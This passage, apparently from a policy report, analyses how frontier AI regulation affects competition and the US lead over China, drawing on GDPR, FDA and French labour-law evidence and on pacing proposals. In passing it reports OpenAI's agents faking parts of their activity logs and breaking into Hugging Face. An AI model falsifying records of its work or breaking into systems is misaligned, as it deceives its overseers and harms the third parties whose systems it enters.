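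The market is already highly concentrated. Menlo Ventures estimates that in 2026 Anthropic received 55 percent of business spending on AI model APIs, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Squaring those shares and adding them gives 4,067 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the standard measure of concentration. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Open-source models accounted for 4 percent of spending but 19 percent of usage, so a measure based on spending understates how much businesses rely on them.

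Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, ranks the companies differently from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at large companies, and its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that OpenAI had about 56 percent of their spending on models. The executives expected OpenAI to have 53 percent in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18 percent each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The surveys cover different customers and kinds of spending, so both investors could be right about their own samples. On either set of figures, three companies receive about nine-tenths of the money.

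The order of the leading laboratories can change quickly, however. According to Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, OpenAI's share of the business market fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025, when Anthropic led with 32 percent. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in less than two years, but it already had its own frontier models and the backing of large cloud companies. Its rise shows that the established laboratories compete hard with one another, but it is much weaker evidence that a company starting today could join them.

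### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about regulation, but they agree that AI will make many rules cheaper to follow. Most tasks in AI safety proposals involve computer work, so AI agents could search a model for weaknesses, run standard safety tests, watch for incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. As the agents improve, a developer should be able to reach the same safety level for less money. Small companies would benefit most, because fixed costs burden them most.

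A law that takes effect before the agents are good enough would still impose the old costs. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", which would delay a rule until affordable tools exist. In their example, Congress restricts the export of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. Checking a model for this ability now takes human experts a great deal of work. The restriction would start one month after the Commerce Secretary found an automated test that gave false positives and false negatives no more than 1 percent of the time. The test would also have to be available to every covered company for at most $10,000 per model, roughly a tenth of the smallest sum The Future Society allowed for an outside evaluation.

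A trigger could also leave the public unprotected if models learned to help with pathogens before anyone built a reliable test, because the restriction would not yet apply. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this risk and say the choice depends on whether lawmakers are more afraid of acting too early or too late. They also warn that someone might use the automated test to train a model to engineer pathogens better.

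Automation would do little to lower several of the other barriers. Agents cannot physically guard a data centre, replace people in tests that require human interaction with a model, or shorten a waiting period fixed by law. If agents cut the illustrative compliance bill from $5 million to $1 million but the three-month hold still cost $30 million, the total would fall by only 11 percent. Automated tests could make official decisions more predictable, and O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that using an approved tool properly might protect a company from negligence claims. But regulators would need to trust the tools, which may be difficult after OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs in July.

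New companies would also need access to the tools on fair terms. O'Keefe and Frazier want regulators to make sure that several vendors compete, because one or two could charge high prices and keep most of the savings. The vendors might include the leading laboratories, whose models would probably be among the best at the work. In that case, a new laboratory might have to pay OpenAI or Anthropic for the tools it needs to compete with them, unless an open-weight model could do the work.

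## What earlier regulation did to new entry

American frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. Economists have long studied rules in other industries, and their results give some idea of when compliance costs, delays and uncertain approvals are enough to keep new companies out.

A law's effect on new entry is hard to measure because economists must estimate how many start-ups would have opened without it. If 100 opened in the year before a law and 80 in the year after, the law might have deterred 20, or the industry might have been shrinking anyway. Economists therefore look for a comparison group, such as the same industry in a country without the law. If the number of new start-ups there also fell from 100 to 80, the law probably made little difference.

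### Europe's privacy law

Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted how companies use the personal data of people in the European Union. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The law also covers foreign companies that serve EU residents, so it is hard to find digital businesses it did not affect.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47 percent. The apps that disappeared together had only about 3 percent of the market, so their loss would have affected few users. The drop in new apps was more serious, because apps launched after the law took effect attracted 45 percent less total use, relative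 to the size of the market, than earlier groups of new apps had. If the law had discouraged only apps that were going to fail anyway, total use would have fallen much less.

Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group. They found that between 38 and 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU disappeared within a year, compared with 42 percent of apps from EU developers. They concluded that the law had affected the whole world, but the exit rates would also be similar if something else had caused the exits.

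Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think the number of apps fell because of Google, which in 2018 began its first large-scale removal of outdated apps from the Play Store. The decline started in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no similar drop. Europe also produced less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law is unlikely to have eliminated a third of its apps. Google's removals could also explain why the apps that disappeared had received fewer updates than the others, which Janßen and colleagues took as a sign that their developers did not want to pay for compliance.

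The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the number of new apps at Apple had also halved by late 2018. Google's purge can't explain that, though a maturing app market might. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers suggest that the law reduced entry, though probably by much less than half. But the survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it left out anyone the law had driven out.

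The GDPR also affected which suppliers companies chose. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and many of these vendors handle personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded the vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, because websites were more likely to keep the largest ones, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook.

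Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where vendor use was still 6 percent lower and concentration 6 percent higher. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. Vendor use had also been growing for years before the law, and without a clean comparison group, Johnson and colleagues could not tell how much of the rebound was that growth resuming.

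Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in EU and American start-ups between January 2014 and April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26 percent relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). For companies less than three years old, the number fell by 30 percent. The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

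*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same economists and Mario Leccese, found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13 percent, but that change was not statistically significant. American investors became more likely to join deals led by European investors, perhaps because local investors understood the new law better.

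Comparing Europe with the United States could exaggerate the damage. Suppose each region had 100 deals a month and investors moved ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe would have 90 deals and the United States 110, so Europe would appear to have lost 18 percent of its deals when it had lost 10 percent. Both papers' data also end in 2019, so they can't show whether European start-ups eventually recovered.

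The GDPR is the closest comparison for companies that build products on other developers' models. Like the European start-ups, many of these companies are small, depend on venture capital and handle customers' data, and the GDPR applies to those with European users. The 30 percent fall in deals for the youngest companies is a good reason to be careful with broad rules on data or the use of AI. However, it does not reliably predict the effects of a security law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because such a law would put no duties on these companies.

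The vendor results could still matter under a narrow law. If a bank were responsible for the safety of the models it used, it might drop a small supplier and keep OpenAI, much as websites dropped small vendors and kept Google.

The app results say little about frontier laboratories, which would hardly notice a legal bill large enough to make someone withdraw a small app.

### Approval before sale

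Drug regulation is a better comparison for frontier developers if the AI law requires official approval. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress in 1962 required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. It also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over clinical research.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared the research productivity of American drug companies with trends in Britain to isolate the effect of FDA rules. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in productivity, while the largest companies saw only moderate declines. The largest companies apparently gained overall because they faced less competition and sold more. Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this outcome, which occurred under a law that Congress passed in response to the thalidomide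 disaster. The comparison is imperfect because Britain also introduced drug safety reviews after thalidomide and the two countries' drug industries differed in other ways.

Large companies also got their approvals faster. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examines 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. It attributes 30 to 55 percent of the large companies' advantage to the FDA's familiarity with them. Officials can't directly observe how carefully a company tests its products, but they learn something from each application. They therefore have less doubt about a company with a long record, which can have an advantage even if its safety record is slightly below average.

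Another part of the advantage came from the order in which drugs arrived. Patients press hardest for approval when no treatment exists, so the first drugs for a disease tend to be approved faster than later ones. Carpenter and colleagues found no consistent evidence that political influence explained the large companies' advantage. Their data on unapproved drugs were incomplete because the FDA keeps pending applications secret. They also cite the economist Mary Olson, who found in 1999 that the advantage had recently disappeared, so it may depend on how the agency is run.

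These results show how a regulator can favour incumbents without being captured by them. Under a law such as the MONITOR Act, officials would soon have reviewed several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A new laboratory submitting its first model would have no such record, and might wait longer even if nobody wanted to keep it out.

The FDA has relaxed some of its rules for medical devices, which provides evidence on the effects of loosening regulation rather than tightening it. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Getting a Class III device approved costs a company about $75 million on average, according to a survey of 204 mostly young companies. For Class II, the averages are $24 million and a ten-month delay. Class I devices generally need no review.

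In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not. The number of companies entering the device market for the first time rose by 600 percent after a move from Class III to Class II, and by 72 percent after a move from Class II to Class I. Innovation increased most among smaller companies with little experience of the FDA.

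The larger percentage is less impressive in absolute terms. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler of Brookings, who discussed an earlier draft, noted that moving from Class III to Class II added 2.3 new devices a year to a starting rate of only 0.5, and that about 30 percent of the increase came from new entrants. Newcomers therefore added roughly seven extra devices in a decade.

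Lighter rules did not make these devices noticeably more dangerous. Rogers found no significant increase in serious injuries and other severe events after devices moved to Class II, and a significant decrease after devices moved to Class I. Manufacturers of Class I devices can't defend themselves in court by pointing to FDA clearance, so they have more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement came mainly from larger companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit.

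There is still a case for reviewing frontier models. Rogers studied established devices, such as soft contact lenses, whose faults were already well understood. He warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a device can fail may increase the risk. People are still discovering how frontier models can fail. OpenAI, for example, found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

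An approval process for AI models as expensive as the one for Class III medical devices would cost 7.5 percent of a $1 billion budget. That is about fifty times what The Future Society expected compliance to cost for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but a well-funded laboratory could still pay it. Delay would do more harm than the expense, because a new model may have only a few months before competitors match it, whereas a patent can protect a drug's sales for years after approval. Thomas's results are therefore a strong warning about slow approval, but they have little bearing on SB 53, which lets a developer release a model without anyone's permission.

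### Rules that depend on a company's size

Lawmakers often exempt small companies from a rule so that it will not drive them out of business. The exemption creates a problem for growing companies, which suddenly become subject to the rule when they pass the size limit. In France, a company must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, once it has 50 employees. Many more French companies stay just below 50 employees than one would otherwise expect.

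Suppose the extra duties cost €40,000 a year. A company with 49 employees could improve its product by hiring five more workers, which would add €25,000 to its annual profit before the cost of those duties. That would leave it €15,000 a year worse off, so it doesn't hire them. If it instead had an idea for an entirely new product that required 40 more workers and added €300,000 a year, it would go ahead and pay for the works council.

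In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of French companies that innovated fell sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. When demand grew in their export markets, companies just below the threshold increased their innovation much less than other companies did. The harm was confined to patents for incremental improvements, and they found no reduction in radical inventions.

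"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" estimates that French labor rules that apply to companies with 50 or more employees reduce total innovation by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss comes from less innovation at existing companies, and a smaller part from fewer new companies. The estimate depends on a simplified model of the whole economy, so it is less certain than the drop in innovation among companies just below the threshold, which is visible in the data.

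A frontier developer would have less reason to stay small. If crossing SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold cost a company $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of its revenue, and its investors would be unlikely to want it to stop growing. A threshold based on training compute is easier to avoid, because a developer can stop training just short of 10^26 operations. If the French pattern held, developers would give up small improvements to stay below the threshold but would cross it for a much better model. Regulators could look for this by checking whether an unusual number of models were trained with just under 10^26 operations.

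Exemptions also help explain why small American companies do not generally bear the heaviest regulatory burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) used government data on about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate how much of each company's wage bill went to tasks that regulation required. The average was 1.34 percent on the paper's most cautious measure.

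The share of wages spent on compliance was highest at companies with around 500 employees, where it was 47 percent greater than at the smallest companies and 18 percent greater than at the largest. If the smallest companies spent 1 percent of their wages on compliance, those with 500 employees would spend about 1.5 percent and the largest about 1.25 percent. Small companies benefit from exemptions, while very large ones save money by giving the work to specialists. A company in the middle has lost the exemptions but is too small to make the same savings.

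This counts against the claim that regulation always burdens small companies most. However, Trebbi and colleagues measured only companies that already existed, and they left out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which is the cost most likely to deter a newcomer. They also combined rules of every kind, from banking to mining, so their averages are weak evidence about any particular law. For AI, the most useful warning is that a laboratory that has just outgrown an exemption may need more help than a start-up with ten employees, which the law probably doesn't cover.

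### Rules that help newcomers

A new rule creates customers for companies that help others comply with it. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-related vendors more than doubled after the GDPR, even as the sites dropped other vendors. Mandatory audits of frontier models would probably create a similar market for independent testers. Start-ups could do well in that market, but it would not add competitors to OpenAI or Google.

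Approval can also help an unknown company win buyers' trust. A hospital can't run its own clinical trial of every drug, so without a regulator it might buy only from manufacturers it already knew. Daniel Carpenter and others have argued that approval therefore builds demand and encourages entry, an argument Rogers mentions. His own results suggest the opposite for established devices, but hospitals already had long experience with those, so they had less to learn from approval. A bank considering a model from a new laboratory would have no such experience, so an official evaluation might reassure it, especially if the results were public and the tests were the same for everyone. Nobody has yet measured whether this benefit would outweigh the cost of the evaluation.

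In a 1995 article that Abiri cites, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued more broadly that a well-designed environmental rule can push companies to find better methods, which may save enough to cover part or all of the cost of complying. For example, a factory that must reduce its waste might discover that it was throwing away valuable material. A safety test could similarly help an AI developer if it exposed faults that also made the model less useful, but it would bring no such saving if it only checked whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

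Common standards can help an industry by giving it a larger market. In 1987 the European Community reserved radio frequencies for a single digital mobile-phone standard, GSM, so manufacturers could sell the same phones across much of the continent. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders over the following decade. Both were already established companies, so their success is better evidence that a standard can help an industry than that it helps newcomers.

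The GDPR was also supposed to give Europe one set of privacy rules, but national regulators enforce it and still differ in important ways. INFORMS lists uncertainty about enforcement as one possible reason investors pulled back. A single federal AI law could spare developers from studying several state laws, but only if they could tell in advance what the regulator would accept.

### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

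Opponents of AI regulation often point to Europe, which has strict digital rules and few large technology companies. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford disputes the connection and blames other differences between Europe and the United States. The European market is still divided by language and national law, and companies there have less access to capital. Harsh bankruptcy laws make founders more afraid of failure, and Europe has done less to attract talented people from abroad.

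The figures on capital support her argument. Venture investment in the EU has averaged 0.2 percent of GDP over the past decade, compared with 0.7 percent in the United States, according to Jia and colleagues. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, while the EU has had 11. If the GDPR reduced the amount invested by 26 percent, the same as the estimated fall in the number of deals, reversing that loss would raise EU investment from 0.2 to about 0.27 percent of GDP, still less than half the American level.

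The timing also partly supports her. Amazon, Google and Facebook all became dominant long before 2018, so the GDPR can't be the reason they are American. But Europe had a privacy directive from 1995, and many of its labour laws are older still. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, concluded in a 2024 report that regulatory burdens and a weak venture capital market had both held Europe back, as Jia and colleagues note. More than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies call regulation and paperwork their greatest challenge.

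Bradford's explanation and Draghi's are compatible if regulation is a real but smaller cause. The causes they identify may also reinforce each other. A European start-up with few potential investors may fail when a new law deters one of them, while an American start-up can more easily find another. If so, the GDPR results would overstate the effect of a similar law on American start-ups. A new American frontier laboratory would benefit less from this difference, because few investors anywhere can provide the billions of dollars it needs.

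## How large the US lead is and what safeguards would cost it

A safety rule would let China overtake the United States only if it delayed American developers by more than their lead plus any delay it caused in China. The United States is ahead by very different amounts in model quality, computing capacity and how widely AI is used, and a safeguard can affect one of these leads but not the others.

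### Better models

One of the latest measurements puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the American frontier. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

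The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it then grew by a day for every day without a better open-weight model. Earlier releases don't suggest a clear trend. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka's method also leaves out Chinese models with unpublished weights and American models that haven't been released. The American lead could therefore be longer than he measured if unreleased models are counted.

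Other public tests give similar results. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them complete tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

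Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is risky because each new closed model can restore the gap, and Mozilla has long campaigned for open software.

The lag is longer on tests that developers can't easily prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, China's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six or seven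 months earlier.

In September 2025, the US government's CAISI reported that in its own tests, the best American models beat DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. Developers in both countries have released several generations of models since then, so the result is little help in estimating today's gap.

People who follow the industry closely tend to estimate a longer lead than the public indexes show. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. Amodei said American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Both men may be allowing for unreleased models, which the indexes can't cover. On this evidence the lead is probably between three and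 ten months, and the lower figures come from the tests that are easiest to prepare for.

### Computing capacity

The American lead in computing capacity is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of total capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of more than six to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack's October 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, put the ratio at about nine to one. Wang put it at about seven to one a few weeks later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten to one.

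The differences between these figures may come from what each author counted, so they don't prove that the lead has grown since 2025. Chip production provides better evidence that it is growing. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited an analysis predicting that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would supply only 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres, so a comparison of the two countries' own capacity underestimates what Chinese developers can use.

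The United States can be far ahead in computing capacity and only slightly ahead in models because, as RAND explains, American companies use only a fraction of their capacity to train frontier models. The rest lets them serve more customers, try more research ideas and support more competing laboratories. A Chinese laboratory may be able to gather enough chips to train one excellent model and still be unable to offer it to as many people as American companies can.

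### Adoption

Adoption is the hardest of the three leads to measure, and the available figures favor different countries. Chinese open-weight models are downloaded in huge numbers, with Qwen alone reaching three billion downloads in six months. But businesses spend far more on American models, because they pay little for open-source models of any nationality, according to Menlo Ventures. Neither figure measures how much useful work people do with the models, since a company may download a model and never use it, or use one heavily and pay almost nothing.

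Price partly explains the difference. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September was three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60 percent as much. Many customers still pay more, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and open models make those tasks cheap only later. A government that wants cheap AI in every factory may not mind waiting a few months for open models to catch up.

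Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A national initiative called AI Plus promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government. If Chan is right, a rule that slowed American research but let companies keep selling their existing models would do little harm to the United States in the contest China cares about most, though a rule that kept finished models off the market would do more.

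### Forethought's case that pacing is affordable

Parrack's essay for Forethought is the most developed argument that the United States can slow AI development without endangering national security. He assumes that slowing down would improve safety. Laboratories might, for instance, face a cap on the computing capacity they use for research while continuing to deploy AI.

He first questions whether pacing would cause any delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If slower development prevented such setbacks, it might take no longer overall than rushing. This is possible, but one company's setbacks don't show that a whole industry would lose no time by slowing down.

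Parrack then argues that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government, and pacing would give them time to improve their security.

The argument is mainly about computing capacity. As AI does more of the work in AI research, a laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Extra researchers bring diminishing returns because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing capacity as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing capacity (the square root of 3.5 is 1.87).

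On these assumptions, the American laboratory could match its rival's research speed with about 29 percent of its capacity. If it used 57 percent, which is twice its rival's capacity, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast as its rival. It could use the remaining 43 percent for safety and security while its lead grew.

Parrack concludes that the United States could field far more AI workers than China even if the two countries' models were equally good, because it would have more chips left to run them. If China has one unit of computing capacity and uses half of it for research, it has half a unit left for deployment. The United States has nine units, so if its laboratories together matched China's half unit of research, they would have 8.5 left, or 17 times as much as China. If three American laboratories each used half a unit for their own research, the United States would still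 have 15 times as much.

The compute argument is not entirely new. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), a summary of the essay, credits earlier work by RAND's Lennart Heim and the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that more computing capacity makes research faster. If American laboratories already did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should grow by almost 11 months a year. The public indexes don't show such growth. The gap on Epoch AI's index has averaged only four months since January, and open models appear to be improving faster than closed ones in Mozilla's data. Parrack's ratio may apply better to future research, when AI does more of the work. Otherwise, either extra computing capacity helps less than he thinks, or Chinese developers make up the difference by copying. If American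 research were 1.9 times as fast, copying would have to supply a little under half of Chinese progress to keep the gap constant.

Parrack also considers three ways his argument could fail. One is that China might pool its computing capacity when the United States could not. If four Chinese laboratories of equal size combined their chips, they would have slightly more capacity than an American laboratory 3.5 times as large as each of them. The United States would then have no advantage on any single project, even though its national capacity was still nine times China's.

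Export controls might also fail. If smuggling, foreign data centres or legal sales cut the American laboratory's advantage from 3.5-fold to twofold, its research would be only 1.4 times as fast at full effort, so it would have much less room to slow down. The argument for pacing therefore depends on chip controls, which many opponents of a slowdown support. Anthropic expects Chinese companies to catch up by 2028 if the US government leaves gaps in the controls.

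Parrack's third worry is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A plan to match China's research speed requires officials to know that speed, but public indexes cover only models that Chinese companies have released. If a secret Chinese project moved ahead, Americans might not find out for months. A three-month lead leaves little room for such a mistake, though a large reserve of chips would help the United States recover.

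### Staff time and calendar time

Many safeguards mainly take up staff time. The Future Society, for example, estimates that internal testing would require five extra staff for three months. While some employees write a safety report or answer an auditor's questions, others can continue training the next model. Such rules might cost a start-up more than it can easily afford, but they hardly affect how soon a leading laboratory reaches a new capability.

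Safeguards slow research when they need the same staff. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic is moving staff to safety work from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. These people normally work on advancing frontier capabilities. A law could have the same effect if it required more safety specialists than companies could hire.

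Holds and pauses delay everyone who needs the model. Their effect on the US lead depends on what researchers can do in the meantime.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November, Amodei announced a six-week delay that moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. He said Anthropic needed the time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic separately limited its internal use of another model during testing.

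Losing the full six weeks would erase a large part of the American lead. Six weeks is almost half of the 93 days that Raschka measured, and between an eighth and a quarter of the six to 12 months that Amodei mentioned. Development is also speeding up. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks in 2026 might bring as much progress as 12 weeks did in 2025.

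However, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI might automate its own development. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even one week would be far less than six weeks.

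A six-week delay to one training run delays the arrival of dangerous AI by two to three days because Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks. Suppose they find one improvement a week that can go into the next model. A run that starts in January instead of November will include six more improvements, so the model will arrive later but be better. The model after that might hardly be late. The main loss is that researchers must work without the help of the November model for six weeks.

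If Lifland is right, the delay shortens the US research lead only slightly. It also postpones dangerous AI only slightly, so its benefit would have to come from the safety and security work Anthropic does during those weeks. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI). Companies would continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly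 worse, but they would be at this disadvantage with every new generation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a stricter rule, a cap on the share of computing capacity a company may use to make its models more capable.

| Safeguard | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| One six-week postponement of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
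| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing capacity for capabilities research | Very rapid progress driven by AI research | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

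These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland describes his figures for the 60–90-day wait as highly uncertain. The ranking of the delays is more believable than the exact numbers, because a rule that applies to every model, or to research itself, should cause a longer delay than a single late start. A year's delay would be longer than nearly every estimate of the American lead in models.

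### A lasting slowdown

Combining Larsen and Dean's cap with Parrack's figures gives an estimate of how the cap would affect a race between two laboratories. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 percent of its computing capacity for capabilities research before the cap. Suppose a Chinese laboratory also uses 64 percent, while an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much total capacity may use only 15 percent. If the Chinese laboratory's total capacity is one unit, it has 0.64 units for this research and the American laboratory has 0.525. If research speed rises with the square root of the capacity used, the American laboratory is about 10 percent slower.

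A lasting 10 percent slowdown would take years to erase a US lead of several months. If both countries would otherwise move at the same pace, American developers would make 0.9 months' progress for every month of Chinese progress, so a six-month lead would last five years.

If half of China's progress came from copying American work, a 10 percent American slowdown would slow China too. Each month, Chinese developers would make 0.5 months of progress through their own research and 0.45 months through copying, because there would be 10 percent less American work to copy. They would progress 0.95 months while the Americans progressed 0.9, so the lead would shrink by 0.05 months every month, and a six-month lead would last ten years. More generally, a lead of L months lasts L / (s(1 − c)) months, where s is the American slowdown and c is the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying.

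Better security could reverse the result. If American companies used the slower pace to block half of the copying, Chinese developers would gain 0.5 months from their own research and 0.225 from copying. Their total of 0.725 is less than the American 0.9, so the lead would grow by about two months a year. The same security without the slowdown would widen the lead even faster. Pacing helps in this example only if companies would not have improved their security otherwise.

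The calculation assumes steady progress, but METR's finding about Anthropic suggests progress is speeding up. If AI soon does most AI research, both a lasting slowdown and a one-off delay could reduce the US lead by much more than these examples suggest.

### How much of China's progress is copied

A developer can learn from a rival by distilling its models, stealing their weights, or using methods the rival has published or failed to keep secret. Safeguards affect these channels differently.

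Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories used thousands of fake accounts to collect its models' answers for distillation, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic is well placed to detect suspicious accounts on its own service, but it also lobbies for tighter controls on China. The number of accounts shows that people tried to copy its models, but not how much the copying improved Chinese ones.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a company that postpones a release also delays when rivals can start distilling that model. This is a reason to think a hold before release would reduce the lead in models by less than the length of the hold. The company would still lose sales.

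Stolen weights would be more valuable because the thief would get the whole model at once. Parrack fears that China could erase most or all of the American lead overnight this way. The 2024 RAND report he cites describes how poorly laboratories protect their weights but does not document successful thefts by China. A theft might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. China would still need chips to run a stolen model, and its smaller computing capacity would limit how many copies it could use. It would also need to develop the next model or steal that one too.

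Publication is the hardest channel to close, because anyone may legally read a paper or study an open-weight model. But none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Freedom Frequency notes that many Chinese researchers work at American laboratories, drawn by higher pay and better access to chips. Tight security rules would do little about what these researchers remember, and rules that drove them away could help China.

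Some advocates of pacing regard copying as one of the main reasons it would be safe. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. *America First*, a Substack essay that draws on a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, makes a similar argument about open models worldwide. The essay acknowledges that the contribution of copying is hard to separate from that of talent, and that Leech may not be confident in his numbers.

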